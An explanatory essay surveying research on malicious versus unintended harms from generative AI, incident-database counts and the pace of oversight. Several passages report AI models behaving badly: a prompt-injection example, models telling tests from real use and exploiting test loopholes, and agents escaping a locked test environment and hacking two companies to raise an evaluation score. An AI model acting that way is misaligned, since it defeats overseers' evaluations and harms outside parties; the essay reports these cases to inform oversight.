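# Malicious and unintended harms from generative AI, and whether oversight has kept pace

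## Malicious harm, unintended harm and what oversight means

Generative AI is artificial intelligence that produces new text, images, audio, video or code on request. Its best-known form is the large language model (LLM), which developers train on very large amounts of text until it can continue a passage or answer a question. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs, as do most agents, which are systems that plan and act with tools over many steps with little human supervision. An LLM's answers come from training, which adjusts the strengths of a vast number of connections inside the model until its output improves, and not from rules that someone wrote out. Even the developer often cannot predict how the finished model will behave.

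Generative AI harms people in two main ways. When someone uses it to hurt or cheat others, this is usually called malicious use, or misuse. Harm that nobody wanted is called unintended harm, though some writers call it accident or malfunction. Researchers, companies and lawmakers disagree about whether oversight, the checking and correcting of AI development, has kept pace with the technology. They also disagree about whether the two kinds of harm call for different safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe, from a filter that blocks certain requests to a law.

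The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) spent more than 18 months working with experts and officials to define harm and related terms. The harms listed in its *Name it to tame it* include injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human, labour and intellectual property rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so a chemical plant that might explode poses a greater risk in a crowded district than in an empty one. In the broad sense, an incident is a reported event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. The OECD uses the word only for actual harm and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a hazard. Neither definition depends on intent, so both fraud and mistakes count.

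### A wrong dose and a fraudulent email

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to take, and the chatbot gives a dose ten times too high in a confident tone. The patient takes it and falls ill. Now suppose a swindler asks a chatbot to write an email that imitates a company director and asks the director's accounts clerk for an urgent transfer. The clerk sends the money.

The wrong dose is a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact. The OECD's *Risks and Unknowns* describes hallucination as unintentional and traces it partly to training data that lacks the correct answer. Medical errors of this sort are well documented. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts, cites a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. The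 study counted harmful answers, not harmed patients, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested, but it does show that the patient's case is realistic.

A model that writes a fraudulent email may be working perfectly. Bengio and colleagues reprint a phishing message that the LLM Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote from an AI-written profile of the target. It praises the recipient's recent paper, proposes a research collaboration and gives a link and a deadline. An honest research coordinator could send the same text, so the harm lies in where the link leads and what the sender plans to do next.

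Developers train chatbots to refuse to help with fraud, so if the swindler states the purpose and the chatbot writes the email anyway, a safeguard has failed. But a swindler who asks only for a brisk note from a director to a clerk gives the model no reason to refuse. A more capable model will tend to get the dose right more often, but it will also write a more convincing email.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, make a similar point about artificial general intelligence, meaning future AI agents of broad ability. They argue that an AI aligned with people's goals still creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise that risk, though in principle some approaches need not. Their concern is catastrophe, but the argument also applies to wire fraud, because a system that faithfully does what its user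 wants offers no protection when the user wants to defraud someone.

### Intended by whom?

Bengio and colleagues define a malfunction as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intends. But the developer and the user can want opposite things. In the swindler's chat, the system does something the user intends but the developer would forbid. The word "intended" is therefore unclear unless it is specified whose intention counts.

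Most developers who build AI models intend no harm, but some build them to cause it. Apps that make fake nude images of real people are the obvious case, and most of them explicitly target women. This is harm by design, and some definitions of misuse don't cover it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines misuse as a user deliberately instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. Nudifying apps don't fit that definition because the developer and the user want the same picture. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) identifies six mechanisms of harm from incident records, and CSET's *Key Takeaways* from that study lists harm by design separately from misuse.

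The deployer offers the model in a product, and may not be the company that developed it. Its intentions are often harder to classify, because it may want something harmless that leads to harm. Bengio and colleagues report that AI products optimised for user engagement, including some companion chatbots, can foster psychological dependence. If a company wants only the engagement but knows that some users will become dependent, it is unclear whether that harm is intended.

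Whether a harm is intended depends on whether "intended" means wanted or expected. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which collected 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and documents, uses the second meaning. It classes a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. By that definition, a company that foresaw users' dependence on its product caused it intentionally. The same dependence is unintended if the word covers any harm that the developer, the deployer and the user did not want. The repository classed 35% of risks as intentional and 35% as unintentional, and the frameworks were unclear about the rest. These shares reflect the concerns in the frameworks and are weak evidence of how often each harm occurs.

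The patient and the swindler are both users who typed a request and got an answer, but only the swindler meant to harm somebody. *Astra* (2026), a risk taxonomy, similarly contrasts a healthcare bot that spreads misinformation because of poor data with state-sponsored disinformation. It assigns design failures to "the AI system" and deliberate harm to the end user. But the people who built the system or offered it to patients can answer for its design, which the system itself cannot do.

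Harm can also come from an attacker outside these parties. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a website or database, and an agent that reads them acts against its user's wishes. An agent looking up the patient's medicine might land on a page where an attacker has planted a false dose. The developer, the deployer and the patient all wanted the right figure, but the attacker meant harm. It makes most sense to call this malicious use by the attacker, even though it looks exactly like a malfunction to the patient. Bengio and colleagues discuss such attacks in their sections on reliability failures and cyberattacks.

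Shah and colleagues sort risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent, and they include the AI itself among the possible actors. Misuse is when the user is the adversary. Misalignment is when the AI knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend, and a mistake is when it causes harm without knowing. Their fourth area, structural risk, covers harms for which no single party is at fault. They acknowledge using "know" very broadly, to include biases instilled by training. Even so, the distinction applies to the wrong dose, which was a mistake if nothing in the model encoded the right figure, but may have been misalignment if the model had the right figure and gave another. The patient could not tell which. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) draws much the same distinctions, and compares AI accidents to the loss of the Mariner 1 spacecraft over a missing hyphen.

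### Where the distinction came from

The distinction between malicious and unintended harm is older than today's chatbots. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines accidents as unintended, harmful behaviour that results from poor design. The intention that matters in this definition is the designer's. An accident happens when a designer builds a system for a particular task, but it produces harmful results that the designer did not expect.

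"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the design went wrong, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as its example. First, the designer may set the wrong objective, so that a robot rewarded for finding no mess might disable its own vision. Second, the designer may know the right objective but be unable to check it often. The robot should throw out a sweet wrapper and keep a stray phone, but it cannot stop to ask about every object. Third, the robot may have the right objective but learn habits in an office that are dangerous on a factory floor. A wrong dose that stems from gaps in the training data belongs in this third category.

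Amodei and colleagues supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but treated these topics as separate from their own. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later matched three of their problems to real-world cases, looking for aspects that such frameworks do not adequately address.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) came out two years after its companion, the accidents paper, and built on a 2017 workshop in Oxford. Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt worked on both papers. Brundage and colleagues defined malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. They wrote that they dealt with deliberate harms, while AI safety research dealt with unintended ones. They added that they meant outcomes harmful "from the victim's point of view", which matters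 because a government that spies on its critics may believe it is doing good.

Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper and new ones possible. One of their examples was spear phishing, fraud using a message tailored to its victim, which took a lot of human labour at the time. The swindler's email is the kind of attack they predicted. They also called algorithmic bias an "unintentional" form of misuse, which would confuse readers who take misuse to mean malice.

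Neither paper had much room for harm without a villain or a faulty machine. Brundage and colleagues expressly set aside mass unemployment and races between competitors who cut corners on safety. Bengio and colleagues now give such effects a class of their own, and divide the risks of general-purpose AI into three:

- Malicious use covers AI-generated content for crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
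- Malfunctions cover unreliable output, such as the wrong dose, and loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot easily regain it.
- Systemic risks come from widespread use across society, and include effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices.

They describe these classes as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. Manipulation, for example, is listed under malicious use, yet the same pages also cover chatbots that manipulate people without anyone having planned it. The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models.

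### Ethical oversight and safety oversight

Ethical oversight of an AI system covers whether the system, and the way its makers produced it, is right, fair and consented to, while safety oversight covers whether it will cause injury or loss. A chatbot that gives every patient the same wrong dose is dangerous, even though it treats them all equally. Another chatbot may give correct doses and be safe, but training it still wronged people if hospitals handed over their medical records without asking them.

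Some ethical harms happen before there is a product to test, so a safety test of the finished model would not detect them. *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) puts these harms in a separate category from unreliable output and malicious use. The category includes the use of personal data without consent and the treatment of workers who label training data. The paper cites an estimate of more than 450,000 such workers worldwide, earning a median of $2.10 an hour, and reports of trauma symptoms among those who label graphic or hateful text.

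The research literature reflects the split unevenly. Hagendorff (2024), in *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI*, reviewed 179 documents and found 378 distinct ethical issues. Fairness was by far the most discussed topic, followed by safety, which is also a research field in its own right. Some official surveys have moved towards covering safety alone. Bengio and colleagues, for example, left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition of their survey had covered, to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capability. The OECD's definition of an incident still includes both violations of rights and physical injury.

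The two kinds of question often arise in the same case. Models perform worse in languages that are scarce in their training data, so a patient who asks in such a language may run a higher risk of being given a wrong dose, which is both unfair and unsafe. A company may also address one kind and neglect the other, for example by employing many people to attack its models but nobody to ask where the training data came from. So anyone who claims that oversight has fallen behind should specify which kind they mean.

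### The four overseers

Company reviewers see a model first and know the most about it. Shah and colleagues describe how staff at Google DeepMind test whether a model has dangerous capabilities, add safeguards if it does, and then try to misuse the model themselves. They recommend keeping this "red team" separate from the people who design the safeguards, so that the two groups do not share blind spots. The obvious weakness of company review is that the reviewers' employer wants to sell the product.

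Outside evaluators include auditors, academics and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Hagendorff found support in the literature for leaving evaluations to independent third parties. But independent evaluators can examine only what a company lets them see, unless a law requires the company to give them more access.

Regulators can make demands that evaluators cannot, and can apply them to every company at once. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues still described most AI risk management as voluntary, and said a few jurisdictions were starting to make some practices legally required. Companies that sign an EU code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

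Courts usually act last, after the harm and only if someone brings a case. They handle ethical questions as well as injuries. American courts, for example, have been hearing claims that companies trained models on copyrighted work without permission, and the OECD expects the rulings to set precedents. If the patient sued over the wrong dose, a judge would have to apportion blame among the developer, the deployer and perhaps the patient. In the fraud case, the swindler is plainly guilty but has to be found first. Bengio and colleagues warn that tracing AI-generated content to its creator is hard, especially when the creator used an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, alter and run.

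## What incident records show about intent

People on every side of the debate over AI oversight cite incident counts, most of which come from a few databases. The best known is the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project that opened in November 2020. It takes submissions from the public, and human editors decide whether AI played a large enough part in each case. The AIAAIC repository, which covers algorithms and automation as well as AI, also relies on manual review. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find cases in news reports in many languages. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both depend heavily on the press, so their records reflect news coverage more than the full range of incidents.

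### Six ways that AI leads to harm

Hoffmann, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), derived the six mechanisms of harm from more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, by tracing the chain of events that led from the AI system to the harm. Three of the mechanisms are intentional:

- Harm by design includes military systems that use AI for targeting, as well as nudifying apps.
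- In misuse, only the user means harm. In 2023, for example, users of the forum 4chan made hateful clips in celebrities' voices with a voice generator from the company ElevenLabs.
- Attacks on AI systems are cyberattacks that make a system behave harmfully or stop working. Most of the attacks in the database were experiments that hurt nobody.

The other three are unintentional:

- AI failure covers errors, malfunctions and bias. Arkansas used an algorithm to set hours of home care for people with disabilities, and it miscalculated for more than 19% of them. The error came to light only when a lawsuit forced an inspection of the software.
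- Failures of human oversight happen when the people who should catch a system's mistakes do not. A testing company's voice recognition software flagged 97% of recordings from an English test as suspicious. Reviewers still declared more than half of those tests invalid, and the UK government cancelled visas as a result.
- Integration harm comes from a system that works as intended in a setting that doesn't suit it. Starbucks used an algorithm to match shifts to expected customers, which left staff with erratic hours and pay.

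Those first cases were not a random selection, so Hoffmann drew a random sample of 200 incidents from the database and sorted them by mechanism. AI failure was by far the most common mechanism, contributing to 89 incidents (44.5%). In 48 incidents (24%), Hoffmann could not tell misuse from harm by design, because outsiders can rarely see which model produced a fake image or malware.

Somebody meant harm in all 48 of these cases, but it is unclear whether only the user did or the developer did too. The 24% figure is therefore a minimum for intentional harm in the sample, because Hoffmann could assign other cases to misuse or to harm by design. Even so, Hoffmann concluded that most incidents came from the unintentional mechanisms.

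### When only generative AI counts

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result. The Carnegie Mellon University researchers combined the AI Incident Database with the AIAAIC repository and kept only the 499 cases in which generative AI was at fault. Two of them practised on a random tenth of the cases, then classified the rest independently and settled every disagreement. For each incident they recorded up to two harms, up to two groups harmed, and every contributing failure.

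Malicious use was the most common failure, contributing to 198 incidents (40%). Li and colleagues counted an incident as malicious use if a bad actor used generative AI to help harm others, for example through fraud, disinformation, defamation or fake sexual images. Problems with how developers collected and used data came second, with 86 incidents (17%), followed by undisclosed or unwelcome use with 80 (16%) and hallucination with 56 (11%).

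The ratio of 198 to 56, more than three to one, overstates how far malice outweighs accident, because the 56 covers only hallucination, which is one kind of unintended failure. Li and colleagues group hallucination with faulty safety features and output that is gibberish or otherwise out of place, as failures that arise in development and evaluation. That whole group contributed to 118 incidents, or 24%.

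The 60% of incidents without malicious use were not all accidents. A good part of the record consists of deliberate acts by people who did not set out to hurt anyone, and these fit poorly under either malice or accident. For example, a developer who copies artists' work from the internet without asking does so on purpose, and a student who hands in a chatbot's essay knows that the teacher expects the student's own.

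Some of the 499 incidents may have involved no harm, because when a report did not make clear whether anyone was hurt, the researchers assumed that someone was. For example, a chatbot persuaded one woman to have her dog put down, and they classified the case as if she had made the wrong choice.

### Victims who never used the system

Most of the incidents that Li and colleagues studied harmed people who had not used the AI system involved. The most common class of harm, which covered impersonation and the loss of rights over one's work or likeness, appeared in 178 incidents. In 177 of them, the harm fell on a person or organisation other than the user. Political and economic harms, such as attempts to sway voters with fake images, appeared in 106 incidents and affected society at large in 105 of them.

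A malicious user who wants to deceive with AI needs another person to deceive. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of data on AI, describes a wave of scams in which fraudsters used AI-generated videos to pose as the Chinese actor Jin Dong. One fan nearly divorced her husband over a nonexistent relationship with the actor. The fraudsters were the AI users, and the actor and the fans were outsiders.

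A hallucinated answer, by contrast, first reaches the person who asked the question. Li and colleagues linked hallucination to harm to users more often than they did any other failure. In the two cases that opened the previous section, the patient who took the wrong dose had used the chatbot, unlike the clerk who paid the swindler.

Li and colleagues see an accountability problem here. People who choose to use a technology normally bear some of its risks as well as its benefits, which gives them a reason to demand safer products. With generative AI, the benefits go mostly to users and developers, while much of the reported harm falls on other people. For example, a woman whose classmate makes fake nude images of her cannot protect herself by choosing a safer product.

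The balance also depends on what the system produces. Text systems were involved in 219 of the 499 incidents, image systems in 93, video in 76 and audio in 49, while the remaining 62 involved more than one kind of output. Hallucination was prominent among the text incidents. In every other group, malicious use was the most common failure, and much of it involved deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people). Deepfakes therefore account for much of the overall figure of 40%, and the share for LLMs alone is probably lower.

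Malicious text may also be scarce in the records because AI is harder to detect in text than in video. Once the victim of a deepfake video call discovers the fraud, the use of AI is obvious, but the reader of a fraudulent email can't tell whether the swindler or a chatbot wrote it. Police presumably record many such cases as ordinary fraud, so they never reach an AI database.

### How much skill misuse took

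An earlier study, *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), looked only at misuse. Marchal, Xu and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, collected 191 cases from news reports, blogs and social media between January 2023 and March 2024. Their data show what misuse looked like in the first boom of generative AI, but cannot show what share of harm is malicious because the study excluded accidents by definition.

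In nearly nine in ten cases of misuse, people used what the tools could already do, such as cloning a voice or writing large amounts of text, and needed minimal technical expertise. The rest involved attacks on the models themselves, and nearly all of those were demonstrations by researchers. Marchal and colleagues found only two real-world examples, a tool that lets artists spoil their images as training data and a chatbot with its restrictions removed.

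The most common aim was to influence public opinion (27% of cases), followed by making money from products and services (21%) and fraud (18%). Impersonation was the most common tactic, and it relied overwhelmingly on audio and video. People more often misused text generators to produce large volumes of text for websites or networks of fake accounts. Simple methods could still do great damage. Fraudsters got $25 million by faking several of a finance worker's colleagues on a video call.

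Marchal and colleagues counted any deliberate use that may cause harm as misuse, so their findings cover more than malicious use. Their cases include two activist groups that recreated the voices of children and others killed in school shootings to press the US Congress to act on gun violence. The data stop in March 2024. They show that misuse needed little skill with the tools of that time, but not what people can do with the far more capable agents of 2026.

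### Why the counts disagree

| Study | Cases | Coverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann | 200, chosen at random | All kinds of AI | AI failure in 44.5%; misuse or harm by design, which of the two unclear, in 24% |
| Li and colleagues | 499 | Generative AI | Malicious use in 40%; hallucination in 11% |
| Marchal and colleagues | 191 | Misuse of generative AI | No share, since the study left out accidents |

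Hoffmann found that most harm was unintended, while Li and colleagues found that malicious use was the most common single cause, even though the two studies drew on overlapping records and appeared in the same year.

The biggest reason the results differ is probably the kind of AI each study covered. Hoffmann's sample includes systems that recognise faces, steer cars or predict which defendants will reoffend. These systems mostly cause harm through errors and are of little use for fraud, whereas generative AI produces content that can be used to deceive people. Li and colleagues explain their result this way, contrasting it with an analysis by Velázquez and colleagues of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, in which most of the harm was not malicious and most of the victims were direct users.

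Hoffmann also has one large class for AI failure, while Li and colleagues divide similar problems among several smaller ones, which makes each look rare. As a rough correction, adding the 25 incidents that involved poor or biased training data to the 118 with failures in development and evaluation gives at most 143, or 29%. That is still far fewer than the 198 with malicious use, so the finer categories do not explain the whole difference.

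The percentages in each study can also add up to more than 100%, because both studies allowed several labels per incident. When a lawyer filed court papers with citations that a chatbot had invented, Li and colleagues recorded both a hallucination and improper use by the lawyer. They assigned 557 failure labels to 499 incidents. For the same reason, subtracting Hoffmann's 44.5% from 100% does not give the share of intentional harm.

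Unclear cases are the last source of disagreement. Hoffmann regards intent as a spectrum, with negligence and recklessness in the middle, but had to classify each case as intentional or unintentional. Hoffmann counted borderline cases as unintentional unless there was evidence to the contrary. In July 2025, for example, the chatbot Grok produced antisemitic abuse and praise for Hitler. According to Stanford HAI, this happened shortly after its developer, xAI, had relaxed its safety filters. The company described a failure of content controls, and critics replied that the harm was predictable. Under Hoffmann's rule, a case like this would count as unintentional unless someone could show that xAI wanted the result. The rule is reasonable, since outsiders seldom know what a company was thinking, but it raises the unintentional total.

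Li and colleagues looked for the failure closest to the harm, which tends to draw attention to the last person who acted. They count fake sexual images as malicious use regardless of who built the tool, so their category includes both what Hoffmann calls misuse and what Hoffmann calls harm by design. Their finding that about two in five reported incidents involved someone who meant harm is the better figure to use for a question about generative AI.

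### What users complain about

Reports from a different group of people give a very different picture. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, which identified 575,000 posts about harm from AI and sorted them into categories. A post could be in more than one category.

Hallucinations and other inaccuracies, including coding errors and ignored instructions, came up in 16% of the Reddit posts. Fraud, scams and impersonation came up in just under 3%, as did deepfakes. False facts alone came up in about 28,000 posts, nearly as many as fraud and deepfakes combined, at about 31,000. In the incident databases, by contrast, malicious use was far more common than hallucination. More than 70% of the Reddit posts were about harm to the person writing, whereas most victims in the databases were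 outsiders.

These numbers are not a more accurate measure of harm. User frustration was by far the largest category, at 45%, and much of it was routine annoyance. The posts include fears as well as actual harms, and they cover delivery drivers' pay algorithms and faulty smart devices as well as chatbots. When the researchers checked a small sample of the posts the LLM picked out, only 70% were about harm from AI. Reddit's users are also younger, more often male and more often American than the general population.

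The comparison does show that the result depends heavily on the source. Journalists are more likely to write about a deepfake of a politician than about a chatbot that gave someone the wrong tax advice. The person who got that advice may well complain online, but someone whose face appears in a deepfake may not know that it exists.

### Rising totals

The most quoted number is the AI Incident Database's yearly total, which rose 55%, from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. The total never reached 100 in any year before 2022. The OECD monitor, which counts incidents more broadly, recorded a monthly peak of 435 in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326.

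Later figures are rougher. Hoffmann put the AI Incident Database at more than 1,200 incidents in October 2025, and Rowe and colleagues put it at over 1,600 about a year later. This suggests that around 400 were added that year, though some may concern older events. Rowe and colleagues put the OECD monitor's total at over 17,000. That is about ten times the database's total because the two projects collect cases differently.

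The rise in recorded incidents from 233 to 362 is not enough to show that AI is becoming less safe, because use of AI was growing at the same time. Some commentators, including Wray (2026) in *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards*, an opinion piece in Newsweek, cite the rise as evidence that safeguards are falling behind. ComplexDiscovery, a trade news site, quotes the same Stanford data as showing that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years and that 88% of surveyed firms had adopted AI. The number of incidents per use stayed level if use grew by 55% between 2024 and 2025, and fell if use grew faster. Nobody has published a measure of use that fits the incident data well enough to settle whether the rate changed.

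As public interest in AI grows, journalists also write about cases they would once have ignored, and more people know they can send cases to the database. Editors check cases by hand, which limits how fast they can add them, and they keep revising the totals for past years. Coverage leans towards English-language media and high-profile events. The totals also don't account for severity, so a crude fake image and a fatal crash each count as one incident.

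Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey avoided some of these problems by surveying business leaders directly. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of firms reported at least one AI incident, but the share of those firms with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The survey left out China, and it too relies on firms to notice incidents and admit to them.

Both databases show a sharp increase despite their different methods, and press interest probably doesn't account for all of it. The total number of incidents also matters, because even if AI became safer per use, more victims would mean more work for the police, courts and regulators who deal with them.

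### Harms that never become incidents

Incident databases record only discrete events, so they miss many harms that build up slowly. Hoffmann's examples include AI's energy use, students' overreliance on AI, and companion chatbots that damage users' relationships. Li and colleagues point out that several gradual harms, such as addiction, isolation and weaker critical thinking, would fall mainly on users. Counting these harms might change the finding that most victims are non-users, and it would increase the number of unintended harms.

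Other harms happen at a particular moment but stay hidden. Employees who use a chatbot against their employer's rules have reason to keep quiet when it goes wrong. Developers find problems in testing that they have no duty to publish. Successful criminals conceal what they did, so the records probably overrepresent clumsy deepfakes relative to competent frauds.

People also tend to report what they can recognise. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 people in the United States scenarios about an imaginary chatbot and asked what could go wrong. Participants were widely aware of failures that appear in the output, such as hallucinations, but often missed those that begin earlier, such as in how a developer gathers training data. A person who does not know that their medical records were used to train a model will not report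 it.

These gaps bias the recorded shares in opposite directions. The attention that deepfakes attract inflates the malicious share, while undetected fraud lowers it. The many small errors that users correct and forget lower the unintended share. The existing records don't show which effect is largest.

Hoffmann wants governments to make incident reporting mandatory and to collect details of the AI system involved. Those details would make it much easier to tell misuse from harm by design in the 48 cases where the two looked alike, because investigators would know which model was used and who built it. Mandatory reporting would also reveal failures that companies now keep private. To compare one year with another, researchers would also need usage figures, which developers could supply from their own records.

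Mandatory reporting would reveal less about malicious use, since offenders do not report themselves and companies often cannot see how the text they generate is used. Surveys that ask a random sample of people whether and how AI has harmed them would catch some of what companies miss. They would reach non-users as well as users, and could count a wrong dose and a fraudulent transfer in the same way. But many fraud victims would not know whether AI was involved.

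## The argument that oversight has fallen behind

Many scientists, officials and AI company employees think that generative AI has outrun the people who are supposed to check and correct it. They often quote rising incident totals, which cannot settle the question because use of AI has grown as well. A better argument starts from how companies build and release AI. It has four premises:

1. AI systems gain abilities and users quickly.
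2. Evidence about the harm they do arrives slowly.
3. Overseers depend on developers for much of what they know about a system.
4. Competition punishes any developer that waits for better evidence.

According to this argument, developers release AI systems before anyone can judge them properly. The systems improve faster than evidence about them accumulates. Outsiders can't close this gap because they depend on the developers, and developers don't wait for the evidence because a rival would overtake them. If companies could wait without falling behind, fast progress would matter much less, since they could keep each model in the laboratory until they finished testing it.

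The argument covers both unintended harms, such as a wrong dose for a patient, and malicious ones, such as a swindler's email. Nobody can say how often a new model will produce either until people have tested it thoroughly or used it for some time.

### Collingridge and Marchant

Versions of this argument are older than generative AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a "dilemma of control". While a technology is new, society can change it easily but knows too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and businesses rely on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

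Gary Marchant, an American law professor, set out the pacing problem, the claim that technology changes faster than the law and institutions that govern it, in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), which he edited with two colleagues. He argued that this happens because many laws assume that technology stands still, and because legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to adapt.

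The two problems need different remedies. Passing laws faster would help with Marchant's problem but would do little about Collingridge's, because legislators still wouldn't know what to forbid. Better tests would supply that knowledge, but they are of little use if no institution can act on the results in time.

Dario Amodei, who worked on the 2016 accidents paper and now runs Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes the pacing problem in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He writes that AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years earlier and now produce most of the code at the big AI companies.

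### Fast growth in ability and use

In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a panel of 40 scientists and other experts to assess AI. The panel's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026) cites AI's rising scores on three difficult tests. The best score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%. On FrontierMath, which tests mathematical reasoning, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. On Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions chosen to be hard for AI, it rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months.

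Progress has also sped up. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 tests into one scale, rose by 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.3 points a year afterwards. The evaluator METR measures how long a software task an AI agent can complete on its own, based on the time a human expert would need. That length used to double every 6.6 months, but since October 2024 it has doubled every 4.6 months. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that later in 2026 an unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been unable to prove for more than 150 years.

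These tests have known faults. A model may have memorised answers from its training data, which inflates its score. Once every leading model scores about 95%, the test is no longer useful for working out which is more capable. But memorisation can't explain a new proof, and the improvement is too large and widespread to be an illusion.

Adoption has also been fast. According to the United Nations panel, over a billion people now use conversational AI every week. The panel contrasts ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in two months, with the internet, which took about 15 years from the creation of the World Wide Web to reach a billion users. The comparison is a little unfair, because a billion is ten times as many, and ChatGPT's first users already had the computers and internet connections that few people had when the web began. Still, a company can now release a new model to an enormous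 number of people in a day.

Growth in AI's ability and use is therefore measured fairly well. But the panel makes a bigger claim, that AI is advancing faster than the ability to measure or govern it, and oversight has no equivalent of the Epoch index. The panel counts more than 40 types of AI governance instrument and says their real-world effectiveness is rarely measured. So the claim that the gap is widening is an inference from measured growth in AI and a good deal of expert judgement about oversight.

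### Why evidence comes late

Researchers can study a harm only after people have used the system, some of them have been hurt, and someone has noticed and recorded it. By the time a study comes out, the developer has often replaced the model. For example, on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, AI agents outperformed human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but succeeded less often on eight-hour tasks. Models had already improved by the time the United Nations panel cited these results, so the panel called them "a floor, not a ceiling".

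The same delay is evident in mental health, where much more is at stake. The panel estimates that at least 24% of American adults use chatbots for therapy or companionship, and says this use is well ahead of the evidence on safety. Studies have since documented harmful responses in 9% of interactions, and families have gone to court over deaths. Even where researchers have good data, they may need years to agree on what it means. For example, employment fell by roughly 15% in relative terms among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages.

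Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the evidence dilemma. Policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive data may allow serious harm in the meantime. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, with more emphasis on the damage a bad early rule can do. For example, a legislature that had written detailed chatbot tests in 2022 would probably have checked single answers, which reveal little about an agent that works unsupervised for hours.

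The UN panel describes the same dilemma, and a United Nations (2026) press release made it the central message of the launch. But the two reports are not fully independent. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Testing before release should produce evidence of a model's risks before anyone is hurt. But a model's test results may be a poor guide to what it does in use, a problem known as the evaluation gap. According to Bengio and colleagues, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go undetected. Volkswagen's diesel cars also behaved differently during emissions tests, but engineers had programmed them to do so, whereas an AI model can develop this behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

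In July 2026, OpenAI revealed an extreme case of exploiting a test. Its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies while trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The companies were Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Modal Labs.

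The United Nations panel still calls the evidence dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It suggests tests that make a model carry out tasks in a changing environment, which are harder to memorise than a quiz but cost more to build. It also suggests tools that examine a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty, and monitoring of models after release. Each of these would shorten the delay. Nobody can say precisely how long the delay is now, because the people who make this argument cite cases rather than measure the time between a model's release and the first sound study of its harms.

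### What overseers are allowed to see

Outside evaluators would have a hard job even if companies showed them everything. The United Nations panel reports that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share. Leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed certain levels of risk, but each sets its own levels, without standard tests or outside verification. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent bodies assess.

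Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. These documents describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable, but outsiders need access to check whether the company followed its plan.

Outsiders depend on developers because developers hold the information. Companies don't necessarily hide bad results, and OpenAI disclosed a very embarrassing one in July. But an outsider who sees only that a model passed can't tell whether the test was thorough or easy.

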